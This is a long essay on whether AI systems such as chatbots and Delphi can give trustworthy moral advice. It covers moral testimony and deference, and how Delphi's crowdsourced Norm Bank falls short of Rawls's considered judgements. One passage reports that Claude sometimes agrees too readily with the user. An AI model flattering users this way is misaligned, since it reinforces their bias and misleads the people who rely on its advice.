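1. Only an adviser with moral authority can give the kind of guidance that a person needs in a concrete moral dilemma.
2. Moral authority requires a life that shows an understanding of what is at stake, and a face, body and voice by which others can tell wisdom from glibness.
3. Machines have neither.
4. So machines cannot give this kind of guidance.

At most, Sparrow concludes, a machine can advise as a book does, by explaining a concept or laying out the structure of a problem. He adds that there is no such thing as ethical expertise and no body of ethical truths on which anyone could train an AI system. (He also argues that a machine cannot be ethical itself, since it could not feel remorse, which is close to Véliz's position on moral agency.)

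The claim about expertise is hard to square with the rest of the paper. Sparrow says that moral questions have right and wrong answers, but also that nobody can calculate how reliable a moral adviser is. If there are right answers, some advisers must reach them more often than others, even if nobody can measure how often. The life-support case is also striking partly because the decision is so serious. Someone who asks an app whether it would be wrong to give away an unwanted present does not seem like a caricature.

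### Hal, tea towels and shy Henry

Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, agrees with Sparrow that there is more to ethics than a fixed set of rules, but she replaces the app in his story with Hal, an AI system that has observed Adam for so long that it can predict most of his choices, including how he would feel about moral matters. Adam is distraught, cannot decide and is running out of time. He considers tossing a coin, but that seems flippant. He realises that he knew his father best and that Hal knows Adam best, so he takes Hal's advice, aware that no answer is perfect and that the responsibility will be his alone. Gogoshin thinks few readers will blame him.

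Gogoshin is probably right about that, but her version changes several things at once. Hal knows Adam, and Adam has thought hard and accepts responsibility. If Adam had thought as hard and accepted responsibility when he consulted Sparrow's panel-of-experts app, we might not have blamed him either, in which case the fault in the original story lay in how he used the machine. Hal's advice is also only a prediction of what Adam would choose given his own values, and it would be just as accurate if those values were bad. Gogoshin acknowledges that this does not make Hal an expert in ethics. Sparrow could class the prediction with the plain facts that anybody may supply, though it is more than Adam could get from a book.

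She also replies that dilemmas have no clear-cut solution for human advisers either, so the difficulty is not unique to machines. In everyday life, she adds, the greater problem is usually doing what one knows is right, and people fail at it through selfishness, impulsiveness or inattention. Even if humans come to notice and care about moral matters through remorse, there may be other ways of doing so.

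She also discusses the tea towel, noting that a person might read a moral message on one without knowing anything about who put it there, probably to sell tea towels, then think it over and decide to apply it in her own relationships. Nikolaj Møller, an ethicist at a Copenhagen consultancy, offers further counterexamples in Media Evolution's 2022 essay *On AI Moral Advisors for Sustainability*. Readers often judge an author wise from the text alone. A completely paralysed veteran who speaks through a synthetic voice can still give good advice. Henry, a devout Christian who stammers and avoids giving advice, has no air of authority, yet his family rightly follow his excellent judgement on Christian morals. Møller holds that what matters is whether the adviser is a better judge than we are.

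These examples count strongly against the requirement of a face and a voice, but less against the requirement of a life. The author, the veteran and Henry have all had one, and their experience is plausibly what makes them worth hearing. Only the tea towel has no relevant life behind it, and its reader considers the message and accepts it for her own reasons rather than taking the tea towel's word for it.

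Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, base their account of AI advice on this difference, which they describe as one between deference and inspiration. In one of their examples, a biologist called Sonja has a colleague who often greets her with the joke that she has messed up the statistics in her new paper. One day the joke makes her think back over her draft, and she finds a real mistake. She learns something true even though her colleague is not sincere and knows nothing about the draft. Landes and colleagues argue that people can learn moral truths from a language model in the same way, without settling whether the model believes or means anything. Sparrow's argument therefore applies much less to people who use a machine's output to think than to people who take its word.

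### The testimony gap

Testimony, in the philosophical sense, is telling someone something that they then have reason to believe because the speaker said it. Most of what people know about history, medicine or the news comes this way. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue that machines cannot testify about anything, moral or otherwise.

They rely on the American philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something means taking on a commitment. A speaker who says that an object is made wholly of copper is committed to its conducting electricity and to its not being aluminium, and must give reasons if someone challenges the claim. The commitment also extends to conduct. Brandom gives the example of a two-year-old who walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire, but has no idea that this is a reason to grab a favourite toy and run. The child can say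 the sentence but isn't able to mean it. Because assertions are commitments, other people can hold a speaker to them by criticising her, no longer listening to her or, if she is a professional, disciplining her for negligence.

If asserting something means taking responsibility for it, and nobody can hold a machine responsible for what it does, then machines do not assert anything. Their outputs are then not testimony, and in themselves give us no reason to believe or do anything. Sparrow and Flenady's explanation of why machines cannot bear responsibility again involves faces and bodies, but the argument works with any other explanation. Most philosophers who write on the subject agree that machines cannot bear responsibility, so Sparrow and Flenady think that most should accept a testimony gap too.

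Critics compare machines to a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" at red things. If the parrot is reliable, a listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, as she could from a light sensor. But the parrot has not described anything, and if the inference is wrong, the mistake is the listener's. People rarely notice that machines are in the parrot's position, because somebody has usually vouched for the machine. A patient who believes a blood test is relying on the laboratory and on the regulator that approved the equipment.

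Sparrow and Flenady allow people to use machine outputs under either of two conditions. A user may observe a system over time, find that its outputs match the facts, and form beliefs on that basis, for which she is then answerable. Or she may rely on someone who vouches for the system, if that person is suitably qualified and the community accepts her as such. The person who vouches need not be able to explain everything that happens inside the machine, but she must have some way to tell whether it works. If someone disputes an output, citing the machine may excuse the person who cites it, but it does not justify the claim. The community can also withdraw its acceptance later, so vouching never permanently settles whether a system can be relied on.

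The argument is weakest in moving from "not testimony" to "no reason for belief". Smoke takes no responsibility, but it is an excellent reason to believe that there is a fire. Sparrow and Flenady accept as much about the parrot, so their disagreement with people who trust machines is narrower than it sounds, and concerns whether the user's reason is the machine's word or what she knows about its record. Sparrow and Flenady also contrast talk with conduct, pointing out that ChatGPT can report that red things are coloured but cannot stop at a red light. That contrast has become less clear because a driverless car does stop, so the argument has to rest on responsibility alone. In the 2026 master's thesis *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell takes the opposite approach and proposes that philosophers who study how knowledge passes between people should model AI systems as testifiers.

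A machine's moral verdicts are harder to trust than a parrot's reports of colours, because we can't independently look to see whether they are right. A user can infer from Delphi's record that most crowdworkers of a certain kind would call an action wrong. To conclude that the action is wrong, she also needs someone to vouch for the crowd's moral judgement. The developers have declined to do this, so she would have to vouch for it herself.

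### Deferring to other people

Philosophers were already debating whether an adult may adopt a moral view on another person's word. Doing so without grasping the reasons for the view is called moral deference. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, points out that whether someone has deferred depends on what sustains the belief. If a friend's advice makes you see a reason, and you then hold the view for that reason, you have not deferred, even though you would never have thought of it without her.

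In a standard example from Alison Hills, Eleanor has always enjoyed meat but realises that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a friend she knows is reliable, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Many people find this odd, though they wouldn't find it odd if she asked the same friend the way to the station. Hills thinks that adults who can work through moral questions themselves have strong reasons to do so, and that refusing to is unacceptable.

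Hills, like Philip Nickel before her, traces the fault to a lack of understanding. Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but she does not know why, so she cannot justify her view to a butcher or work out whether it also covers oysters. Sarah McGrath is more interested in what the oddness implies about morality. If there are moral facts that are hard to discover, some people should know them better than others, and deferring to them should seem as ordinary as deferring to a geographer. Since it does not, anyone who believes in such facts has to explain why. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) lists other possible explanations, including that testimony cannot pass on moral knowledge and that relying on it damages one's character.

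Howell's paper is the closest of these to the present subject, although he wrote it a decade before ChatGPT. He imagines Google Morals, an app that answers moral questions as Google Maps answers questions about routes, and asks what would be wrong with using it even if we knew it was reliable. One common answer is that nobody can identify a moral expert, because to check the expert's record we would already need to know the right answers. Howell replies that we can test an adviser on questions we can judge and then rely on her for others. This is reasonable with a person but riskier with a language model. Delphi, for example, got genocide wrong even though it did well on everyday questions about white lies and lifts to the airport.

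Howell also doubts that a lack of understanding is the only problem with deference. He imagines Urkel, who has a complete grasp of moral theory but no moral intuitions. Urkel asks Google for his basic premises ("Is causing pain unnecessarily a bad thing?") and derives everything else from the replies. He can explain his judgements as well as anybody, but something is still missing. Ursula, by contrast, is bad at explaining herself but reliably does and feels the right thing, and we admire her. Howell concludes that the trouble with deferred beliefs is that they are isolated from the rest of a person's character. Someone who gives to charity because Google Morals recommends it may sincerely want to do right, but her giving does not come from generosity. Even so, Howell does not think that deferring is always a mistake. Children and people in emergencies have to do it, and an adult who would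 otherwise do something wrong usually should, though it would have been better if she had not needed to.

*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) argues that people rely on each other's moral judgement all the time. In one example, Tom and Sara's families have both offered money for their wedding. Sara's family is poorer, so the couple ask a friend whose judgement they trust whether it would be fair to ask Tom's parents for a larger share. Nobody finds this disturbing, and Sliwa gives two reasons why it is sensible. The couple's interest in the answer may bias their own judgement, and the friend may be better at recognising unfairness, as an experienced doctor is better at reading X-rays. Sliwa thinks the examples used against moral testimony are disturbing for reasons unconnected with testimony. If a man beside a lake phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his suit to save a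 drowning child, we are shocked that he didn't already know the answer.

Another reply, in the blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), is that testimony may be second best without being bad. Eleanor would be better off if she understood why eating meat is wrong, but ignoring her friend would deprive her of the knowledge that it is wrong without giving her that understanding.

The defenders seem to have the stronger argument about people, at least for everyday questions like Tom and Sara's, but their reasons apply only partly to chatbots. A chatbot has no stake in who pays for a wedding, but it is given only one side of the story and, as Anthropic found with Claude, sometimes agrees too readily with the user. It may therefore repeat the couple's bias instead of correcting it. Sliwa thinks people learn the skill of recognising unfairness through practice, for instance by growing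 up with many siblings. Her later paper, *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, criticises Hills for leaving out the importance of first-personal experience. A language model has processed an enormous amount of writing about unfair treatment but has never had to share things with siblings. Whether the writing can replace the experience is an open question, so a reader could accept everything Sliwa says about friends and still not accept that it applies to machines.

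### A broken promise, with and without reasons

Suppose a woman has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday. She then learns that her brother, who lives abroad, will be in town only that day. She asks a chatbot whether she may break the promise, and it says she may.

The reply may be correct, but if she believes it on the chatbot's word, all the objections above apply. She probably knows little about how well the chatbot judges promises, and no person has vouched for this verdict. She cannot tell whether the answer would have been different if the friend had nobody else to help, or if the visitor had been a cousin. And a friend left to carry a sofa downstairs alone does not have to accept "the chatbot said it was fine" as a justification.

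Now suppose the chatbot gives reasons. It suggests that the promise was meant to keep the friend from having to move alone, and two other people are coming. It adds that there is still time to warn the friend, and that the user could offer to help her unpack on Sunday. The user can check each part of this. She can find out whether the two others are really coming. She can test the principle behind the advice, that a promise binds less tightly when its purpose will be met anyway, by asking whether she would accept it from someone who cancelled on her. She may also notice something the chatbot missed, perhaps that the friend is moving out after a divorce and wanted company more than help with the boxes. In that case the argument fails and the user should go.

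If she checks the reasons and accepts them, the chatbot's standing matters much less. Her belief rests on the reasons, so by Howell's definition she has not deferred. She can explain herself and deal with the next case, as Hills requires. When she tells her friend that two others are coming, the claim is her own and she can answer for it, as Sparrow and Flenady wanted a human to do. Sparrow's point about whose problem it is still holds, and is especially clear with a promise, because her friend could release her from it but no adviser could.

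Reasons help only if the user examines them. Someone who skims them and feels reassured is still deferring, perhaps with more confidence than before. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports experiments in which the advice influenced people whether or not it came with an argument. Even true reasons can mislead by leaving out a fact such as the friend's divorce, which a user will miss if she checks only what is on the screen.

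Landes and his co-authors therefore want developers to build "inspiration machines", which help users make up their own minds, rather than "authority machines", which issue directives. Where an authority machine would tell a diner to order the vegan pizza instead of the steak, an inspiration machine might ask why someone would choose the pizza. They prefer a Socratic design that mostly asks questions, but they recognise that a question such as "are you sure you want to order steak?" can still be an instruction. The machine also needs some credibility. In another of their stories, Sonja laughs off a question about her statistics from a colleague who is always joking, but would take the same question seriously from one trained in statistics. Landes and colleagues conclude that users have to respect the machine enough to consider its suggestions, but not so much that they simply obey. Yang (2026),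 in *Against Moral Deference*, likewise holds that artificial moral agents need not undermine practical wisdom.

People can also treat a machine's verdict as one piece of evidence among others. If the woman had been confident that she could cancel, the chatbot's disagreement would be a reason to think again, even before she saw its argument. The strength of that reason depends on how often the chatbot is right when she is wrong. She could learn this about a friend over the years by seeing how things went when she ignored the friend's advice. She may never learn it about a chatbot, because its developer can replace the model before she knows when to trust it.

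## Snap judgements and considered judgements in crowdsourced data

Critics of Delphi see little reason to trust its crowdworkers' moral judgement, because the workers made snap judgements, given quickly, on little information and with no chance to revise them. Delphi's makers, however, claim to follow a philosopher who was unusually careful about which moral judgements deserve trust.

### What Rawls asked for

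John Rawls was an American political philosopher, best known for *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In an earlier paper, *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), he asked whether there is a reasonable method for deciding between people whose interests conflict. He proposed to look for one in roughly the way logicians look for rules of good reasoning from evidence. They begin with particular inferences that everyone accepts as sound, then try to state principles that would yield them. Rawls wanted to do the same with particular moral judgements.

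Jiang and colleagues write that this procedure "foreshadowed" Delphi. In their account, Rawls imagined asking various people about many moral scenarios and looking for common patterns in their answers. They say this was unrealistic in 1951 but is feasible now with crowdsourcing and neural networks.

Their summary leaves out most of Rawls's restrictions. He did not want the judgements of various people. He wanted those of competent judges, whom he defined by four characteristics:

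1. They have normal intelligence. Rawls deliberately set this bar low, since he thought ordinary people have as much moral insight as brilliant ones.
2. They know what an average person knows about the world, and they also know the particular facts of any case they judge.
3. They are reasonable. They go by evidence, look for reasons on both sides, reconsider when someone gives them cause to, and try to allow for their own prejudices.
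4. They have a sympathetic knowledge of the interests at stake, from their own lives or by imagination, and weigh each interest as carefully as if it were their own.

Rawls complains that ideologies reserve knowledge of justice for one race, class or institution, and he chose four characteristics that people anywhere can have. On his view, then, crowdworkers' judgements cannot be dismissed just because the workers are not philosophers. A critic would have to argue that they lacked one of these characteristics or worked under bad conditions.

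Rawls also meant the judgements to be raw material for a set of principles in ordinary language, which an average competent person could apply to the same cases and reach the same verdicts. Delphi produces no such principles. It reproduces verdicts using 11 billion parameters, and nobody can read a principle off them and discuss it. Jiang and colleagues accept that Delphi covers only part of Rawls's method and present it as a foundation for later work.

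### How the workers produced the judgements

Most of the Norm Bank comes from one dataset, Social Chemistry. Forbes, Hwang and colleagues built it from 104,000 one-sentence situations (*Social Chemistry 101*, 2020). About 32,000 were titles of posts on a Reddit confessions forum, and 30,000 were titles from another Reddit forum, "Am I the Asshole". Another 30,000 were sentences from a collection of short everyday stories, and the remaining 12,000 were headlines from the American advice column Dear Abby.

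The researchers took only the titles and headlines. A post on "Am I the Asshole" normally describes a quarrel at some length, and other users then ask questions and argue about it. Crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk saw only a short phrase such as "banning my ex from my Spotify account".

The worker then wrote between one and five "rules of thumb" inspired by the situation, rather than saying whether the person in it had acted rightly. She was to write as if explaining the basics of good behaviour to a five-year-old. The workers wrote 292,000 of these rules, which average ten words each. A typical rule is "It is rude to run a blender at 5am".

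The instructions steered workers away from judging the particular case. In one training example, the narrator is angry with a sister for staying away from their father's funeral because of his criminal past. The guidelines reject the answer that the father had caused his daughter distress and that the narrator should not judge her too harshly. They approve a general rule that families may cut off contact with someone who commits serious crimes. Forbes and colleagues sensibly wanted rules that make sense on their own and apply to new situations, but only the rejected answer reads as if its writer had thought about this particular family.

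A worker, usually a different one, then split each rule into an action and a judgement and placed the judgement on a five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good". The instructions told this worker to transcribe the rule's judgement, not give her own. If she disagreed, she could show it only through a separate question about what portion of people would probably agree, with five bands from under 1% to over 90%. The fields that Jiang and colleagues list as taken from the dataset to train Delphi do not include these estimates. So Delphi apparently learned a rule against hurting pets in the same way as a rule that an annotator thought half the population would reject.

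The smaller datasets work differently:

- For ETHICS, the researchers wanted clear-cut cases, and Delphi's makers used the short scenarios with a right-or-wrong label.
- For Moral Stories, workers received a rule as a prompt and wrote a seven-sentence story around it, with one action that followed the rule and one that broke it. The verdict therefore came first, and the worker invented an act to fit.
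- For Scruples, workers read descriptions of two actions and picked the less ethical one. Delphi's makers used these pairs in 2021 but leave them out of the journal version.

Scruples also contains 32,000 real anecdotes, with the verdicts that Reddit users gave after reading the full posts. These verdicts are probably the closest thing to considered judgements in any of the sources, but according to Talat and colleagues, Delphi's makers used the pairs of actions instead.

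Jiang and colleagues, not workers, chose the wording of the verdicts for the ETHICS scenarios and the social media posts in Social Bias Frames. They took phrases from a handwritten list to match each yes-or-no label.

### Who the workers were, and how far they agreed

Jiang and colleagues describe the people behind the Norm Bank as "educated, white crowdworkers in the US". They had no direct access to the workers, so they relied on those original papers that reported this information. Social Chemistry likewise states that it studied the norms of English-speaking cultures in North America.

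Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, reused Social Chemistry and obtained more detail from its creators. All the annotators lived in the United States and did the work between November 2019 and May 2020. One example rule in the instructions is that it is good to shake hands with an opponent even if you lost. During those months, public health authorities began telling people not to shake hands. Most norms change more slowly than this, but a dataset records what people thought at the time they were asked.

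Jiang and colleagues report paying the workers who graded Delphi's answers an average of 15 dollars, presumably per hour, which is decent by the platform's standards. But paying by the task rewards workers for finishing quickly, and none of these tasks rewarded them for reconsidering their answers the next day.

Agreement is hard to assess, because most of the 292,000 rules have labels from a single annotator. There is an exception of 400 rules that 50 people each labelled, out of a pool of 100. Galarnyk and colleagues measured agreement on these with Krippendorff's alpha, which is

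α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The annotators' score was −0.032, so they disagreed about 3% more than chance would predict.

Annotators were asked what portion of people would agree with a rule, not whether the rule was right, and people who share a view can still guess differently at how widely others share it. Alpha also falls towards zero when nearly all the items deserve the same answer. If almost everyone accepts most of the rules, annotators have little real difference to detect between them, and the remaining variation is mostly noise. The low alpha is good evidence that one worker's estimate of public opinion is very unreliable, but weaker evidence that workers disagree about right and wrong.

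### A wedding invitation

Rawls set seven conditions for a considered judgement, in addition to the four characteristics of the judge. A real example from "Am I the Asshole", printed by Forbes and colleagues, makes them easier to understand. Someone wants to withdraw a wedding invitation from a friend, or perhaps an ex-friend, for disparaging the marriage. One rule derived from the post is that it is reasonable to rescind the invitation if the person is no longer your friend.

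| Rawls's condition | How the wedding rule does |
|---|---|
| The judge will not suffer for deciding one way rather than the other | Met, as long as the researchers accept her work either way |
| The judge does not stand to gain from the decision | Met. She doesn't know the people involved |
| The case is a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary one that is not especially difficult | Partly met. The quarrel comes from a real post and is ordinary enough, but she wrote a general rule and did not decide the quarrel |
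| A careful inquiry into the facts comes first, and everyone concerned has a fair chance to give their side | Not met. She read one line by one of the parties |
| The judge feels certain | Unknown. The labelling task asked about other people's agreement, not her own confidence |
| Competent judges at other times and places decide similar cases in the same way | Unknown for most rules, since only one person labelled them |
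| The judge does not reach the verdict by systematically applying ethical principles | Hard to apply, because the rule is a small principle itself |

The worker is much better placed than the couple to be impartial about their friend, which is an advantage of asking strangers.

Her failure to inquire into the facts is serious, however. She did not find out what the friend said, who passed it on, or whether it was gossip or a warning about the groom. Rawls sets this condition because without the relevant facts a judge can reach a just decision only by luck. The failure also means that she is not a competent judge in this case, since a competent judge knows the particular facts.

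The last row has a less obvious problem. Rawls wanted judgements that were "intuitive", by which he meant that the judge had not worked them out from a theory. He warns that intuitive does not mean impulsive, and that such a judgement may follow thorough inquiry and much reflection. He needed this condition to avoid arguing in a circle, because verdicts that people reach by applying a principle cannot be used to test it. Social Chemistry collected the principles directly from people. That is fine as a survey of the rules that Americans profess, but it skips the step on which the rest of Rawls's procedure depends, which is collecting judgements that people made without applying a principle.

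The same wedding produced two other rules. Under one, if you are paying for a celebration, you may invite whoever you want. Under the other, it is tacky to tell someone they can't come after inviting them. A person deciding the case would have to weigh these against each other, but the Norm Bank stores them as separate items. *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (2022) found that many situations in the Reddit part of Social Chemistry had only a few rules, most of them supporting one side. The researchers had to create rules for the other side by replacing the judgement words with their opposites.

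The workers who contributed to the Norm Bank were usually recalling a rule they had known since childhood, which takes a few seconds however careful one is. They were seldom judging a case too quickly, so "snap judgement" is not quite the right name for most of what the Norm Bank contains. The difficulty comes when Delphi applies what it learned from these rules to a case that someone has to decide.

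### Health advice, religious rules and missing facts

Besides the soy milk, Talat and colleagues give other examples of verdicts that are not moral. According to Delphi, people shouldn't drink coffee if they are pregnant or if they are Mormon. Talat and colleagues read the first as a matter of health and the second as a rule of a particular church. Delphi also labels cleaning a toilet bowl with a national flag "indefensible", which they class as a political position. They add that "should" is ambiguous in everyday English. "Should I do my homework?" can be about what the speaker wants, what would serve the speaker's goals or what the rules require, and only the last could be an ethical question.

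Such verdicts come from the training data. Social Chemistry has one category for advice, such as that it is good to take medicine your doctor prescribes, and another for remarks such as "It is nice to be tall". Forbes and colleagues say they would rather have had rules about morality and social norms, and that later users might filter out the others, but they kept all the rules for their own experiments. The rules about smoking include both that it is bad to expose others to second-hand smoke and that cigarettes are bad for your health. A person who smokes alone on her balcony is being imprudent, but a machine that has learned to use "bad" for both imprudence and wrongdoing may give her the impression that she is doing wrong.

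This complaint matters less than the one about missing facts, because a filter could easily remove the advice but could not restore circumstances the worker never saw. Rao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), some of whom helped build Delphi, showed how much these circumstances matter in *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?* They took 115,000 actions from Social Chemistry and had a language model write contexts that would make each one more or less acceptable. Setting a fire, for example, is fine at a barbecue but wrong as revenge. This produced 578,000 contexts, and human raters judged 85.9% of a sample of 1,000 to be valid.

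This figure does not measure how often context matters in ordinary life, because the researchers looked for contexts that would change a verdict and discarded those that did not. It does suggest that a worker who judges "setting a fire" without context imagines the circumstances herself. She may picture a dry forest, while the person who later asks Delphi about it wants to light a barbecue in a garden.

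People's moral judgements can depend on how a dilemma is presented as well as on its facts. Talat and colleagues cite *Virtual Morality* (Francis and colleagues, 2016), an experiment on the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to stop a runaway vehicle from killing several people is to push one person into its path. Some participants read the dilemma and said what they would do, while others had to act in a virtual reality simulation. In both of the paper's studies, participants in the simulation were more willing to sacrifice one person than those who read the dilemma. It is not clear which response we should trust. People in a simulation know that nobody will die, and their hearts were beating faster, which Rawls might not have counted as a favourable condition for judgement. But the result makes it harder to infer a person's moral view from her answer to a line of text.

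### Asking again and asking differently

Rawls required considered judgements to be stable. He gave the example of an unstable case in which a third of competent judges decide one way, a third decide the opposite way and a third do not know what to say. Judgements are also unstable if the same judges decide one way today and another tomorrow. Researchers collecting moral data usually ask each person only once, so they cannot detect this second kind of instability.

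Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked the same people the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order of presentation. Each question described patients who needed a kidney when only one was available, and participants chose who should get it. On the controversial cases, participants changed their answers between 10% and 18% of the time on average, with large differences between individuals.

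Whether this is a lot of instability depends on how the data will be used. Someone who gives the same answer more than four times in five plainly has a view. But a researcher who asks her only once will sometimes get an answer she doesn't usually give, and a model will be trained on it as if it were her usual one. Answers were also less stable when people took longer to respond and when they found the case difficult. This suggests that haste was not the main cause, since we would then expect the quick answers to be the unreliable ones.

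In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani and colleagues (2025) found some of the reasons by interviewing 20 people about similar kidney decisions. The participants weighed the same facts about patients differently and used shortcuts to simplify hard comparisons. Some changed their minds, and some lacked confidence in their answers, for instance because the description left out information they wanted. Twenty interviews are too few to establish how common any of this is, but they show that one-click answers leave out information, since a person who is torn and a person who is sure can click on the same patient.

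The available answers also affect the result. The best-known case is the Moral Machine, an online game in which a driverless car is about to kill someone and the player chooses between two outcomes. For example, the car may stay in its lane and hit an elderly man, or swerve and hit a child. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported nearly 40 million decisions from players in 233 countries and territories. Worldwide, the strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Players also showed preferences about people's sex, fitness and social status. The players were volunteers who had found the website, and young men were heavily over-represented.

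Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected to the Moral Machine's forced-choice format. A player who thinks the car should ignore age and status can't say so and still has to pick someone. When they added an option to treat the people equally, most participants chose it for characteristics such as these. The Moral Machine team defended its approach in a published reply.

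Both formats have some merit. If a car must hit one of two people, treating them equally does not settle where it should steer, unless that means choosing at random. A forced choice can show which way people lean in that situation. But people who lean towards saving the child may not want engineers to program cars to prefer children, and a carmaker or legislator would need to know what people want programmed. Someone who read only the 2018 results could easily conclude that the public wants cars to rank people by status, when much of the public says the opposite if given the chance.

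The Norm Bank has a milder version of this problem. Delphi can give a neutral answer by calling an action discretionary, and workers on Social Chemistry could skip a situation they found unclear. But they could not ask a question, or say that it depends on what the friend said about the marriage, because a rule had to contain a judgement and an action. The Scruples pairs are closer to the Moral Machine, since workers had to pick one of two actions as the less ethical, even if both seemed equally bad or both seemed acceptable.

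### Workers who ask a language model

All of this assumes that a person gave the answer. Researchers collected the Social Chemistry data more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, so this is a fair assumption for Delphi. It is much less safe for similar datasets built now.

Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated from the style of the summaries and records of the workers' keystrokes that between 33% and 46% of the workers had used a language model. The study had only 44 workers, and summarising medical abstracts is a tedious task that people would like to hand over. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, asked participants on another platform whether they had used a language model to answer written survey questions, and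 about a third said they had.

Neither study is about moral judgements. Clicking on "bad" or "good" takes less effort than writing a summary, so workers are presumably less tempted to use a chatbot for it. But a task like Social Chemistry's, which asks for several original sentences about each situation, closely resembles the tasks in which people cheat. If a worker pastes in a chatbot's rule about wedding invitations, the researchers get a fluent and sensible sentence that nobody has judged to be true. A model trained on such sentences learns to reproduce an earlier model's output, which its makers would still describe as human judgements.

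### In defence of quick answers

One argument for crowdsourced judgements is that many moral questions do not need reflection. Running a blender at five in the morning in a shared flat is rude, and someone who asked for a week to think about it would not be showing more moral seriousness. Rawls himself preferred ordinary cases that are not especially difficult, because people have had the chance to think about them beforehand. A worker who writes a rule about noise in ten seconds may likewise be drawing on years of living with other people.

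Experiments also suggest that thinking longer changes moral judgements less than one might expect. In *The Intuitive Greater Good*, Bago and De Neys (2019) gave participants dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several, and asked for two answers to each. Participants had to give the first answer quickly while keeping a visual pattern in mind, which left them little capacity for reasoning, but could take as long as they liked over the second. In most cases where participants ended up choosing to save the greater number, they had already given that answer under pressure. Psychologists had often supposed that people reach this answer by reasoning their way past a gut reaction.

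This is good evidence against the idea that speed itself makes an answer bad. But more time helps people who have something to think about, such as new facts or another person's objection, and the participants had only the same few sentences both times. The result therefore fits well with the kidney studies. In both, the trouble with one-line cases seems to come more from what the description leaves out and how hard the choice is than from how fast people answer.

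Jiang and colleagues also argue that the intuitions of crowds are surprisingly stable across demographic groups. They rely on the philosopher Joshua Knobe's review of studies of how people respond to philosophical thought experiments. If he is right, it matters less that the annotators were mostly white and American. The philosophers Stephen Stich and Edouard Machery dispute his conclusion in a published reply. Philosophical intuitions are also a broad category, which includes views about what names refer to as well as what people owe each other.

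Delphi's errors suggest that this stability has limits for judgements about manners and customs. Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi calls eating with your left hand "normal" in India and Sri Lanka, where people regard it as unclean and offensive. American workers could hardly have known this from experience. In Rawls's terms, they lacked sympathetic knowledge of the interests at stake, though they may have been as intelligent and fair-minded as he could wish. Working with a few people from Sri Lanka would have helped them in a way that more time would not.

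### Where the charge fits

The charge is weak when the conduct is familiar, the stakes are low and the description already contains the relevant facts. For example, a crowd of Americans answering in a hurry can reliably judge whether it is rude to talk loudly in an American library. A large share of the Norm Bank consists of cases like this.

The charge is much stronger for quarrels, which is a problem because "Am I the Asshole" is meant for judging them. Each title describes a conflict between at least two people in the words of one of them, so even a fair-minded reader of the title can't do justice to the other. The charge is also strong for hard trade-offs such as the kidney cases, where people change their answers and say they would like to know more, and for customs that the annotators have never lived with.

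Researchers can partly sort the cases in advance. When Jiang and colleagues built a test set from difficult questions that visitors had put to Delphi, they collected five judgements of each and separated the questions on which all five agreed from the rest. They accept that some situations are inherently ambiguous and that reasonable people disagree about them. A dataset that recorded whether annotators agreed on each item, and what each annotator would have wanted to know, would cost more than the Norm Bank and probably be much smaller, but it would also be much closer to what Rawls described.

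Rawls's condition about hearing everyone concerned applies to a machine's verdict as well as to its training data. When a user tells a chatbot about a fight with her sister, the chatbot can ask what the sister would say, which the Mechanical Turk worker could not do. If it declares the sister in the wrong without asking, it has also made a snap judgement.

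## From what most people think to what is right

Even if every annotator had heard both sides of each quarrel and thought about her answer for a week, the Norm Bank would still be a record of what certain people think, though their judgements would be better. Someone who asks Delphi whether she may withdraw a wedding invitation wants to know whether it is right to do so, and other people's opinions settle that only if there is some reason to rely on them.

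A descriptive claim is about what people think or do. "Most Americans think it is rude to run a blender at 5am" is descriptive, and a survey could show that it is false. A normative claim is about what people ought to think or do, as in "You shouldn't run a blender at 5am". A person can accept one and reject the other without contradicting herself. For example, anyone who campaigns against a popular injustice knows what most people think and believes they are mistaken. David Hume complained in the eighteenth century that writers on morality pass from "is" to "ought" without explaining how. On the usual reading of Hume, descriptive premises never yield a normative conclusion without a normative premise.

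### How a forecast becomes a verdict

Imagine that 100 annotators judge the same situation, in which a woman reads her husband's messages because she suspects an affair. Fifty-five write "it's wrong" and 45 write "it's okay". Training adjusts the model to make −Σ log p(*j* | *s*) as small as possible. If *q* is the probability that the model gives to "it's wrong", and the rest goes to "it's okay", these examples add the following amount to the sum:

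−55 ln *q* − 45 ln(1 − *q*)

| Probability given to "it's wrong" | Amount added to the sum |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 69.3 |
| 0.55 | 68.8 |
| 0.90 | 109.4 |
| 0.99 | 207.8 |

The amount is smallest where 55/*q* equals 45/(1 − *q*), which is at *q* = 0.55. A near-certain prediction makes it much larger, because each of the 45 dissenting labels then adds 4.6. The same holds with more than two possible answers, so a model does best by matching the annotators' proportions. Talat and colleagues likewise say that even a very good model would give roughly the result of polling the population that supplied the labels, at the time it supplied them.

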